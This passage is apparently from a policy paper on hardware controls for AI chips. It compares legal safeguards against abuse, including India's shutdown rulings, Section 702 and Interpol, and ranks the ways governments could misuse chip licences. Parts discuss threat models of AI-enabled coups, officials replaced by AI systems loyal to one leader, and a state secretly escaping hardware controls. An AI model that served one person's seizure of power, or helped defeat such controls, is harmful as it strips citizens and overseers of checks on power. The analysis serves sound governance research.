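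Simmons also tested whether people care about treaties. She asked respondents in the US and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made intelligence harder to collect. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that their country had ratified a treaty banning such abuse. This raised the share answering "yes" from 56 to 67 per cent in the US and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia. The result seems to conflict with the experiment in which telling Americans that torture was unconstitutional had little effect, possibly because Simmons surveyed students, faculty and people at academic conferences. She describes them as well-informed opinion leaders, and they may care more about international law than the public does.

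Another of her findings suggests that a chip treaty could attract members that are less sincere than those of a human rights treaty. She and Richard Nielsen looked for evidence that governments gained aid, investment or trade by ratifying two major human rights treaties, and found almost none. If ratification brings no reward, most governments that ratify probably mean at least some of what they sign. A chip treaty might offer access to advanced chips, which would give a repressive government a strong reason to join and make whatever promises membership required.

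Simmons's research supports Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that states should put protections into national law as well as a treaty. She and two colleagues found that countries that had ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely. Treaties and constitutions were each separately associated with better protection of rights, and treaties also worked through the constitutions they influenced. A person whose rights appear in both has more courts and officials to appeal to.

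### Internet shutdowns

The closest existing equivalent to switching off someone's chips is an internet shutdown, in which a government orders telecommunications companies to cut or severely slow their service. The digital rights group Access Now (2026) and a coalition of other organisations counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from Access Now's totals of 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. According to CADE Project's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*, Myanmar alone had at least 95 in 2025.

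These counts depend on someone noticing and reporting each case, so better reporting could explain part of the rise. A day without mobile data in one district also counts the same as a month-long blackout of a whole country. The Internet Society (2026) measured time instead and found that China spent the most days under a shutdown, because of one very long case. It also warned that deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to identify. Operating licences could create the same difficulty, since a chip that receives no signature stops whether an official has refused to sign or a server has broken down.

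India's Supreme Court has set detailed rules for communications shutdowns. On 4 August 2019, the authorities cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir, shortly before the central government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions because they prevented her newspaper from working. The government gave the judges only a sample of its orders.

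The Court ruled on 10 January 2020, 159 days after the shutdown began. It held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet. It required the authorities to publish every shutdown order, show that it was necessary and proportionate, and review it regularly, and it barred indefinite shutdowns. A chip statute would need similar protections. But the Court did not restore Bhasin's connection. It told the authorities to review their own orders, and high-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

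The same newspaper could have lost its chips in 2019, received an equally impressive judgment five months later, and still not got them back. When another group asked for faster internet in Kashmir in May 2020, the Court sent the question to a committee of senior officials, led by the top civil servant in the ministry responsible for internal security.

Later compliance was poor. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept records of shutdowns across the country. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the judgment. Eleven of the 18 had not published their shutdown orders, which the Court had required them to do. Of the 127 shutdowns the two groups counted, 37 were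 meant to stop cheating in exams, although the rules permitted shutdowns only for a public emergency or public safety.

Limits on the length of each order did not help much either. In 2020 India's government capped a single order at 15 days. When ethnic violence broke out in Manipur in May 2023, the state government kept people off the mobile internet for about seven months by issuing one short order after another. Mahan Air's repeatedly renewed suspension exposed the same weakness in US export law, but the Manipur orders affected millions of people.

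The judgment's overall effect is hard to measure. Access Now counted 121 shutdowns in India in 2019, 84 in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The lower figures might reflect the judgment, or just fewer protests and fewer reports. There is no similar country without such a judgment to compare with India. States' failure to publish their orders is stronger evidence about its effect, because the Court's instruction was clear and researchers could check whether each state had followed it.

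Courts can be more effective when the official who gave an order had no authority to give it. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's minister of state for national security ordered an internet shutdown during protests over fuel prices. A group representing journalists and another representing human rights lawyers challenged the order in the High Court. Within a week the court ruled that the law did not give the minister this power, and the telecommunications companies restored service. The judge did not have to weigh the security threat, and the companies could lawfully ignore the order.

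A chip law could do the same by naming the only official who may refuse a licence and voiding any unpublished refusal. Cloud companies would then have a simple legal reason to keep serving a customer. But a telecommunications company can carry out a court ruling itself because it controls its own switches, whereas a cloud company could not replace a missing government signature. A ruling on operating licences would therefore work as quickly only if the judge also had a key to sign them.

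### Searches under Section 702

People rarely know when an agency has searched their messages, whereas they notice an internet shutdown. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also obtain messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collection for information about a particular American. A special court approves the general rules every year but doesn't approve each target or search.

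The rules failed badly. A court opinion released in May 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. One analyst had searched for all 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate's campaign, although only eight of the names had a sufficient connection to foreign activity. FBI staff also searched for people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Civil liberties groups wrote in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* that the FBI had also searched for members of Congress, journalists and political commentators. Officials could search the receipts from guarantee processors in a similar way.

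The FBI then stopped including the Section 702 collection in its staff's searches by default, so they had to choose to include it. Staff also had to write down a reason for searching for an American and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year, 57,000 the year after and 5,500 in the year to November 2024.

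Part of the first drop was unrelated to the reforms, because roughly 1.9 million of the first year's searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers who had attacked important US infrastructure. Even without these, the number fell by more than 80 per cent within a year. This is the largest change after officials tightened the rules in any case discussed here. Some of the measures were very simple, which suggests that default settings in the software for reading chip records could matter as much as the wording of a statute.

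But the count includes only the searches that the FBI records. FBI director Kash Patel says that more than 99 per cent of searches now comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, disputes this. It says that a court criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging these as searches, which kept them out of both the audits and the annual count. The ruling remains secret, so nobody outside the government can tell how many searches are missing.

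The designers of flexHEGs could reduce this problem by encrypting chip records and keeping the decryption keys in a system that logged each time they were used. An official who applied a filter would then leave the same trace as one who typed in a name. The log would not cover records that an agency had already decrypted and copied to its own computers, so the statute would have to restrict copying as well.

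The people whose messages the FBI searches seldom get a chance to object. Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident accused of trying to support terrorists, pleaded guilty in 2012 without knowing that surveillance under Section 702 had contributed to the case. The government told him in 2014. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that some of the searches had violated the Fourth Amendment but still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. Someone the government never charges would probably never learn of the searches.

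Congress has one strong means of control over Section 702, which expires unless Congress renews it. In 2024 it renewed the law for only two years, and a proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212 to 212 tie. On 29 April this year, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House bill included monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering the bill, and the law lapsed in June.

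The surveillance continued under orders that the special court had already approved, which last until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the administration wanted Congress to renew the law before January, when a Democratic majority would take over and could demand stronger protections. In the second half of November, supporters of renewal were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which is also expected to contain the Chip Security Act.

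The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, even though it did not stop the programme. For chip controls to end when their own law expires, the statute would have to cancel every order and release every chip on that day. Otherwise an agency could issue long-lasting orders shortly before the deadline and keep enforcing them afterwards.

### Interpol's ban on political cases

Interpol's rules clearly limit what it may be used for, but it relies on governments to tell it the truth. Police forces in its 196 member countries use it to exchange information. A member can ask for a red notice, which is a request to police everywhere to locate a suspect and, if their own law permits, arrest the person so that the member can seek extradition. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution strictly forbids it to undertake activities of a political, military, religious or racial character.

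Interpol has a list of forbidden purposes, and its staff check red notices before publishing them. Anyone who believes that a notice breaks the rules can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body whose decisions have bound the organisation since 2017. The Commission is supposed to decide a request for deletion within nine months of accepting it. Most of the proposals for chips would provide fewer safeguards than these.

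Governments have still misused the system. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, because of a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia had recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain, and Interpol's policy bars notices against refugees when the country they fled requests them. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held al-Araibi for 76 days because Bahrain had by then asked for his extradition directly.

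His case was one of many. The BBC reported in January 2026, using leaked files, that at least 700 people wanted by Russia had complained to the commission over about a decade, and that at least 400 of them had succeeded. Hundreds of improper requests had therefore got past the first check. The success rate can't be applied to all of Russia's requests, though, because people with good cases are more likely to complain. Interpol does not publish most notices, so some people learn of theirs only when a border guard stops them.

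Interpol's first check depends largely on what the requesting country says. A government that wants to arrest an opponent can accuse the person of fraud instead of dissent, and Interpol's staff may have little evidence to the contrary. Reviewers of chip shutdowns would face the same difficulty unless they heard the user's side first.

Governments have also avoided the political check. Turkey has reported critics' passports as lost or stolen, which puts the passport numbers into an Interpol database that border guards consult. The entry looks like routine information about a document rather than a request to arrest someone. A government could likewise report a critic's chips as stolen, and the licensing authority might let the chips' licences lapse without checking whether the report was politically motivated.

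People harmed by abusive Interpol notices have few other remedies. National courts can refuse extradition but generally cannot order Interpol to do anything. A US appeals court confirmed in 2022 that Interpol was immune from a lawsuit by Oussama El Omari, who said that the United Arab Emirates had obtained a politically motivated notice against him. An international body that supervised chips would probably want similar immunity. If it had immunity, its own complaints procedure would be users' only protection unless the treaty creating it gave them access to some other court.

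Governments also face few consequences for misuse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several countries asked Interpol to suspend Russia. Interpol kept Russia as a member but added checks on Russian requests. It had good reason not to suspend Russia, because police still need Russian help to find murderers and drug traffickers.

### Four features compared

The cases differ in whether victims notice the abuse, whether someone independent must approve the government's action beforehand, whether organised groups can sue, and whether a government faces consequences for breaking the rules. The entries below are rough judgements, since conditions vary between countries and over time.

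| Limit on government | Does the victim notice? | Independent approval beforehand? | Can organised groups sue? | Does defiance cost the government anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights of unions, parties and religious groups | Usually at once | Seldom | Yes, in their own name | Often: members can protest and vote |
| Individual constitutional rights | Often, but not if the abuse is secret | For some searches and arrests | In some countries | Usually little |
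| Human rights treaties | Depends on the abuse | No | In countries where courts apply the treaty | Little, unless local campaigners or sanctions impose a cost |
| Internet shutdowns in India | At once | No, officials order and review them | Yes | Little, even for ignoring the duty to publish |
| Section 702 searches | Almost never | A court approves the annual rules, not each search | Yes, but they can seldom prove that the agencies searched their messages | Yes: Congress may refuse to renew the law |
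| Interpol notices | Often only when police stop the person | Interpol staff check red notices | Not against Interpol | Little: extra checks on later requests |

Visibility alone does not seem to be enough to make officials obey legal limits. Everyone in Kashmir knew the internet was off, and newspapers and campaigners could go to court, but officials still ignored much of the judgment. FBI searches were almost invisible to the people they concerned, yet their number fell sharply after the surveillance court criticised the FBI and while Congress was deciding whether to renew the FBI's powers. Organisational rights also appear to work when members can make repression politically damaging. Better conduct is therefore most closely connected with how much officials stand to lose by defying a limit, which agrees with the PNAS review's finding about enforcement.

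Six cases can't prove this, particularly because researchers measured success differently in each. Better software may have contributed as much as fear of Congress to the fall in FBI searches. There is even less evidence about independent approval, the safeguard lawyers would most naturally choose for chip shutdowns. None of the six requires an independent body to approve every individual action, though overseers of the agreement on terrorist-finance data can block single searches.

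Refusing an operating licence would resemble an internet shutdown in India, since the owner would notice immediately and could usually sue. The law would mainly have to deter disobedience. Secret use of chip records would be more like a Section 702 search, so the law would also have to ensure that people learn, at least after some delay, that an agency has examined their records. A shutdown of one owner's chips would also attract far less attention than an internet blackout. Millions of people could see the blackout in Kashmir, and even their anger did not restore the connection quickly, whereas a laboratory whose licence had lapsed might have to persuade the public that anything had happened.

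## Abuses that would remain possible

A hypothetical case can show how the safeguards would work together. A governing party wants to stop an AI laboratory with close ties to the opposition. The laboratory owns 2,000 AI chips and is about to train a model that will help the opposition examine government spending and write campaign material. Training starts on day 10 and will take 90 days at full speed. The country votes on day 120.

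The country has signed a treaty that limits chip controls to listed security threats and lets users complain to an independent body. Its chip statute requires written reasons, notice and a hearing, and its constitution protects free speech and property. The country is also one of five states that must approve any change to the common rules.

### The laboratory and the election

If the chips are verification-only, the party needs a pretext. Officials accuse the laboratory of exceeding the treaty's limit on training and demand all its records. The statute lets the laboratory refuse, and the chips keep running while the two sides argue in court. The laboratory can also use the hardware to prove that the run is below the limit without revealing its data. The treaty complaint probably fails, because the independent body is unlikely to rule before the election. The chip safeguards don't prevent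 a tax investigation or a police raid on an unrelated charge, but the party could have used those methods without hardware controls.

Under a common ruleset, the party cannot single out the laboratory. It could propose that all chips refuse to train models for political persuasion, but four other governments would have to sign, and at least one would probably see no reason to. Even if all four signed by day 60, the old firmware could stay valid until as late as day 150. After that, the constitution gives less protection, because a national court could strike down the rule but could not remove it from the chips.

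A licence that only the national government can sign gives the party its best chance of halting the laboratory's chips. If the licence runs out on day 20 and officials ignore the renewal request, they break the statute, and a judge with a signing key can restart the chips within days. A judge without a key might rule too late, as India's Supreme Court did when it took 159 days to rule on the Kashmir internet shutdown. A free-speech claim would probably take even longer, because the laboratory would have to prove that officials acted for political reasons. A seven-day emergency order, extended once for another seven days, would delay the end of training from day 100 to day 114.

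A dishonest official might do better to slow the chips down than to stop them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary, because a complete shutdown is too drastic for some threats and disrupts other work on the same system. This would be useful against a real danger, but an official could also use it to delay the 90-day run. At 80 per cent of full speed, the run would take 112.5 days and finish on day 122, two days after the election, and the laboratory might mistake the slowdown for a cooling fault. The statute would therefore have to cover slowdowns as well as shutdowns, and the chips would have to alert their owner whenever a limit applied.

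If a licence from any one of the five states is enough, another government can sign and the refusal has no effect. But the party can tell voters that a foreign power is keeping the opposition's AI running, and perhaps prosecute the laboratory for foreign interference. The government that signed also gains some influence over the laboratory, because it could later refuse to sign again. If the police seize the chips, only the country's own courts can help.

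The safeguards mostly work in this case because the party acts alone and fairly openly, and does not control the country's courts. Other governments would find ways around these disadvantages and abuse the controls.

### When the approvers agree

Governments can agree on rules that mainly benefit governments, so requiring every approver's signature might not ensure, as Aarne and Petrie expect, that new rules reflect a real international consensus about risks. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime without a vote, although human rights groups had warned that it would help states spy on their critics. Countries that join must help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, with some grounds for refusal, and each largely decides for itself which crimes are serious. The same governments might agree that chips should report anyone who trains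 a model on leaked official documents.

Adding more approvers gives limited protection against a rule that most governments would like. If each of five approvers independently has a 70 per cent chance of approving such a rule, the chance that all five approve it is 17 per cent. If they consider four such rules a year, the chance that at least one passes that year is 52 per cent. Repeal also requires all five signatures, so an abusive rule needs to pass only once. A baseline ruleset would still protect small clusters, but probably not one with 2,000 chips.

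Approvers could also harm a particular group with a neutral-sounding rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might require models to pass a test for deceptive or manipulative behaviour. They exclude "misinformation" from their discussion of safety because people disagree about it within and between countries. The difference between manipulation and persuasion is hardly clearer, so a model that wrote effective campaign leaflets might fail the test.

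A test can also put small developers at a disadvantage through its cost. A $2 million test adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but doubles the cost of a $2 million one. Large developers might support the test for that reason. Before signing, the approvers could publish an estimate of who would bear the cost, which would make the discrimination harder to hide.

Countries without a signature would be the easiest to harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2024 research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose computing anyone can rent), and only 30 of those countries offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. A country that imports its chips or rents them abroad could not block a harmful rule or credibly threaten to build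 chips without it.

Petrie and colleagues describe a partial remedy called controlled deployment. A developer would send its model in encrypted form to another state's flexHEG devices. The receiving state could use the model privately but could not copy or alter it, and the developer could not take it back. This would protect a country from losing a model it already had. But it would also preserve any restrictions the developer had built in, perhaps including a refusal to discuss subjects the exporting government disliked. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, avoid this problem, and compressed versions of the smaller ones run on consumer hardware that the controls would exempt. A country that wanted to train its own models would find them a poor substitute.

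### Emergencies, amendments and captured courts

A government may be able to suspend laws that constrain it by declaring a state of emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2016) reports that nine out of ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. Bjørnskov's *State of Emergency* reports that half of the governments with such provisions used them to declare a state of emergency during the Covid-19 pandemic.

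*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have declined over some period, 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. That edition suggested that an emergency can be a symptom of a democracy's problems and also make them worse. Political trouble may lead a country both to declare an emergency and to lose democratic rights.

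Natural disasters offer a somewhat better test, because governments cannot choose when they happen. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that human rights suffered more after a disaster in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. More people also died where an emergency gave the government more additional power, even after accounting for how many people the disaster had affected. They did not expect this result, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. A chip law should therefore make emergency shutdowns hard to start as well as short.

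The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* found a clear link between emergencies and democratic erosion in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from the Swedish research institute V-Dem. He gave up that power in June but later declared new emergencies. In May 2022 his party, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify another state of emergency. A party with that majority could also amend the constitution to repeal a right to compute.

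In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and put the media under military control, but the emergency failed. Legislators entered the parliament building and voted against the declaration within three hours, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after making it. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did little to carry out their orders.

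A government that stopped renewing licences would need far fewer people to obey it, but it could stop chips only as their licences ran out. If licences expire evenly over time, refusing renewals during a six-hour emergency would stop less than 1 per cent of chips with 30-day licences, and 25 per cent of chips with one-day licences. Longer licences would therefore give a legislature more time to end an abusive emergency before many chips stopped.

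A patient government could take over the courts instead. In 2012 Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them. The European Court of Justice ruled in November that this was unlawful age discrimination, but the authorities had already filled many of the posts. If a few judges held keys that could restart chips, a government that wanted to control the chips would have a particular reason to fill those judges' posts with its own choices.

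Hardware design can make a government's capture of a key-holder permanent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each checking whether the chip has permission to run. The system could require permission from several independent bodies. Ansari explains that the keys for checking their signatures would sit in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This would prevent an attacker from adding a false signer, but if a government took over a real one, nobody could replace that signer on existing chips.

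Even a captured licensing office depends on its staff, who might refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace such officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A government would probably automate licence renewals, because they are routine. For military AI, Forethought recommends that orders go through several officials, possibly with a judicial veto. A chip law could similarly require a named person to sign every licence refusal.

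### Secret orders and pressure on manufacturers

In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups, including those of people outside Britain. British law forbids companies from revealing such orders, so the public learned of this one through a leak. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest optional encryption for backups in Britain.

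A government could send a similar order to a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. Public source code would make it harder to hide a new surveillance function in the firmware. But it would not expose an order to hand over records that the chips already keep, or an order for a cloud company to copy a customer's files before they reach the guarantee processor. A law could require the government to inform the customer after a fixed period, but the government would usually decide whether secrecy was still necessary.

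Officials may not need to issue an order if the manufacturer wants something from them. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. A company that depends so heavily on official goodwill might delay one laboratory's replacement parts after a hint from officials, and the laboratory would see only a late delivery. The laboratory could buy from another manufacturer, if one outside that government's influence made chips that could run the laboratory's software.

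### When one state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried that, under a common ruleset, a state could secretly discover how to free many of its chips from the controls at once. It could then, for example, train a model with 10^27 operations while every other state's chips still blocked training runs above 10^26. If the others found out and wanted to remove their own limit, they would need every approver's signature, including that of the state that had escaped the controls. Without it, they would have to find their own way around the controls or manufacture new chips, and either could take years.

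Aarne and Petrie warn that the states left behind might take drastic action to prevent such a concentration of power. They add that the possibility alone could make a common ruleset unacceptable to important states. One remedy would let each state release its own chips from the common rules after a public countdown of, for example, 60 days. This would limit how long the other states stayed at a disadvantage, but the rules would then never guarantee restraint for longer than the countdown.

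Even the quick response that verification-only chips allow would come too late if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the rules. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible.

A state's escape from the controls could also endanger its own people. Forethought argues that a coup becomes much more likely if a few people have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. A president would have such access if their own AI project were exempt from limits that applied to every company and opposition party.

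In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state brings all advanced AI development under a government agency, citing national security. He uses the AI to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, which people blame on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. This scenario depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as political strategy and hacking. But the first step, centralizing AI development, could look like a reasonable security measure, and a government could use chip controls to carry it out.

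The same hardware might also help prevent a coup. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's armed forces consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled the AI would control the country. Reliable guarantees about who could command those systems might help keep the armed forces under civilian, democratic control.

### Ranking the remaining routes

The table lists the routes from most to least dangerous. The order is a rough judgement that gives equal weight to how few people must cooperate, how well they can hide the abuse, and how hard the harm is to reverse.

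| Route | Who could carry it out | How visible it would be | Whether the harm could be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret orders | One minister or agency, sometimes with a judge's approval | Hidden from the user, perhaps permanently | Chips can restart, but nobody can recall copied data |
| Secret escape from the rules | One of the few states able to defeat the hardware | Hidden until the results appear | Possibly never, if the lead becomes decisive |
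| Pressure on a chip maker | A few officials in the maker's home country | Looks like an ordinary commercial delay | Deliveries can resume, but the lost time is gone |
| Capture of courts or key-holders | A governing party with a secure majority and several years | Each step is public, but the purpose is open to dispute | Usually only after a change of government |
| Neutral-looking rules | All the approvers, or enough votes to pass a rule | The text is public, but the motive may not be | Repeal needs the same signatures |
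| Emergency powers | A head of government, often with parliament's consent | Obvious to everyone | Yes, if users survive until the emergency ends |
| Rules that harm states without a signature | The approvers | Public, but the victims have little influence | The rule can change, but lost development is hard to recover |
| Open agreement to harm the approvers' own citizens | All the approvers | Public | Repeal needs every signature |

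Secret escape would be the most severe of these abuses, but it ranks second because it requires a technical breakthrough, whereas governments already issue secret orders. Open agreement among the approvers ranks last because it needs the most cooperation and would attract the most attention. But if it happened, no approver would be left to object on the victims' behalf.

### Would governments impose oversight anyway?

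Petrie and colleagues' general answer to these dangers is that governments alarmed enough to adopt flexHEGs would impose oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make that oversight more private and multilateral. Aarne and Petrie add that the US already monitors and controls chip exports heavily and may demand much more intrusive reports in future. We should therefore compare flexHEGs with the alternatives an alarmed government would choose, such as inspectors who read a laboratory's files.

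The main objection is that abuse becomes more likely when enforcement is ready-made and needs few people. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour could let them enforce laws selectively against opponents. Chip controls could have a similar effect. To close 200 data centres by force, a government might need 50 officers at each, or 10,000 people, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. If the chips needed operating licences, a handful of officials could close the same data centres by not signing the licences.

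A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let q be the probability that a government imposes strict controls if flexHEGs do not exist, and H the average harm from abuse if it does. Let r and h be the same quantities if flexHEGs do exist. FlexHEGs reduce the expected harm from abuse only if

r × h < q × H.

If strict controls are certain with or without flexHEGs, flexHEGs only have to be less harmful than the alternative. But if flexHEGs raised the probability of strict controls from 30 to 60 per cent, they would have to cut the average harm from those controls by more than half to reduce the expected harm.

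Supporters must therefore assume that governments become alarmed before the hardware is in place. Nvidia's location software is evidence against this, since it became compulsory for some cloud companies during a dispute over smuggling, without alarm comparable to that over nuclear weapons. Supporters must also assume that frightened governments would choose the private, multilateral version, but a government in a hurry might prefer a licence it could introduce without negotiating with its rivals.

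Critics, too, must assume that cost and staff shortages do much to restrain governments now, and that law and public opinion would not be enough by themselves. They must also assume either that AI will not become dangerous enough to need such strong controls or that other methods could contain it. If they are wrong about the danger, a world without flexHEGs could end up with cruder and more extensive oversight.

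The supporters' reply is fairly convincing for verification-only chips, which could replace inspections that reveal much more. It is weak for licences controlled by one government, because these add the ability to disable chips remotely, which most governments do not have. Forethought's work on coups gives another reason to avoid creating that ability. Forethought argues that many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if they found an easy way, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts.

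Tighter safeguards would also slow down an honest government facing a real danger. If a hearing takes ten days and the chips keep running, the 2,000 chips in the invented case could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, assuming 10^15 per second each. That is about a sixth of the 10^25 operations above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10^25, more than eight times that threshold. A law could therefore require a hearing before officials stop a small cluster, but let them pause a very large training run at once and hold the hearing within days. This would not help against a terrorist group that already had a dangerous model, because running it might take only a few chips, and ten days' notice would give the group time to use it or copy it elsewhere.
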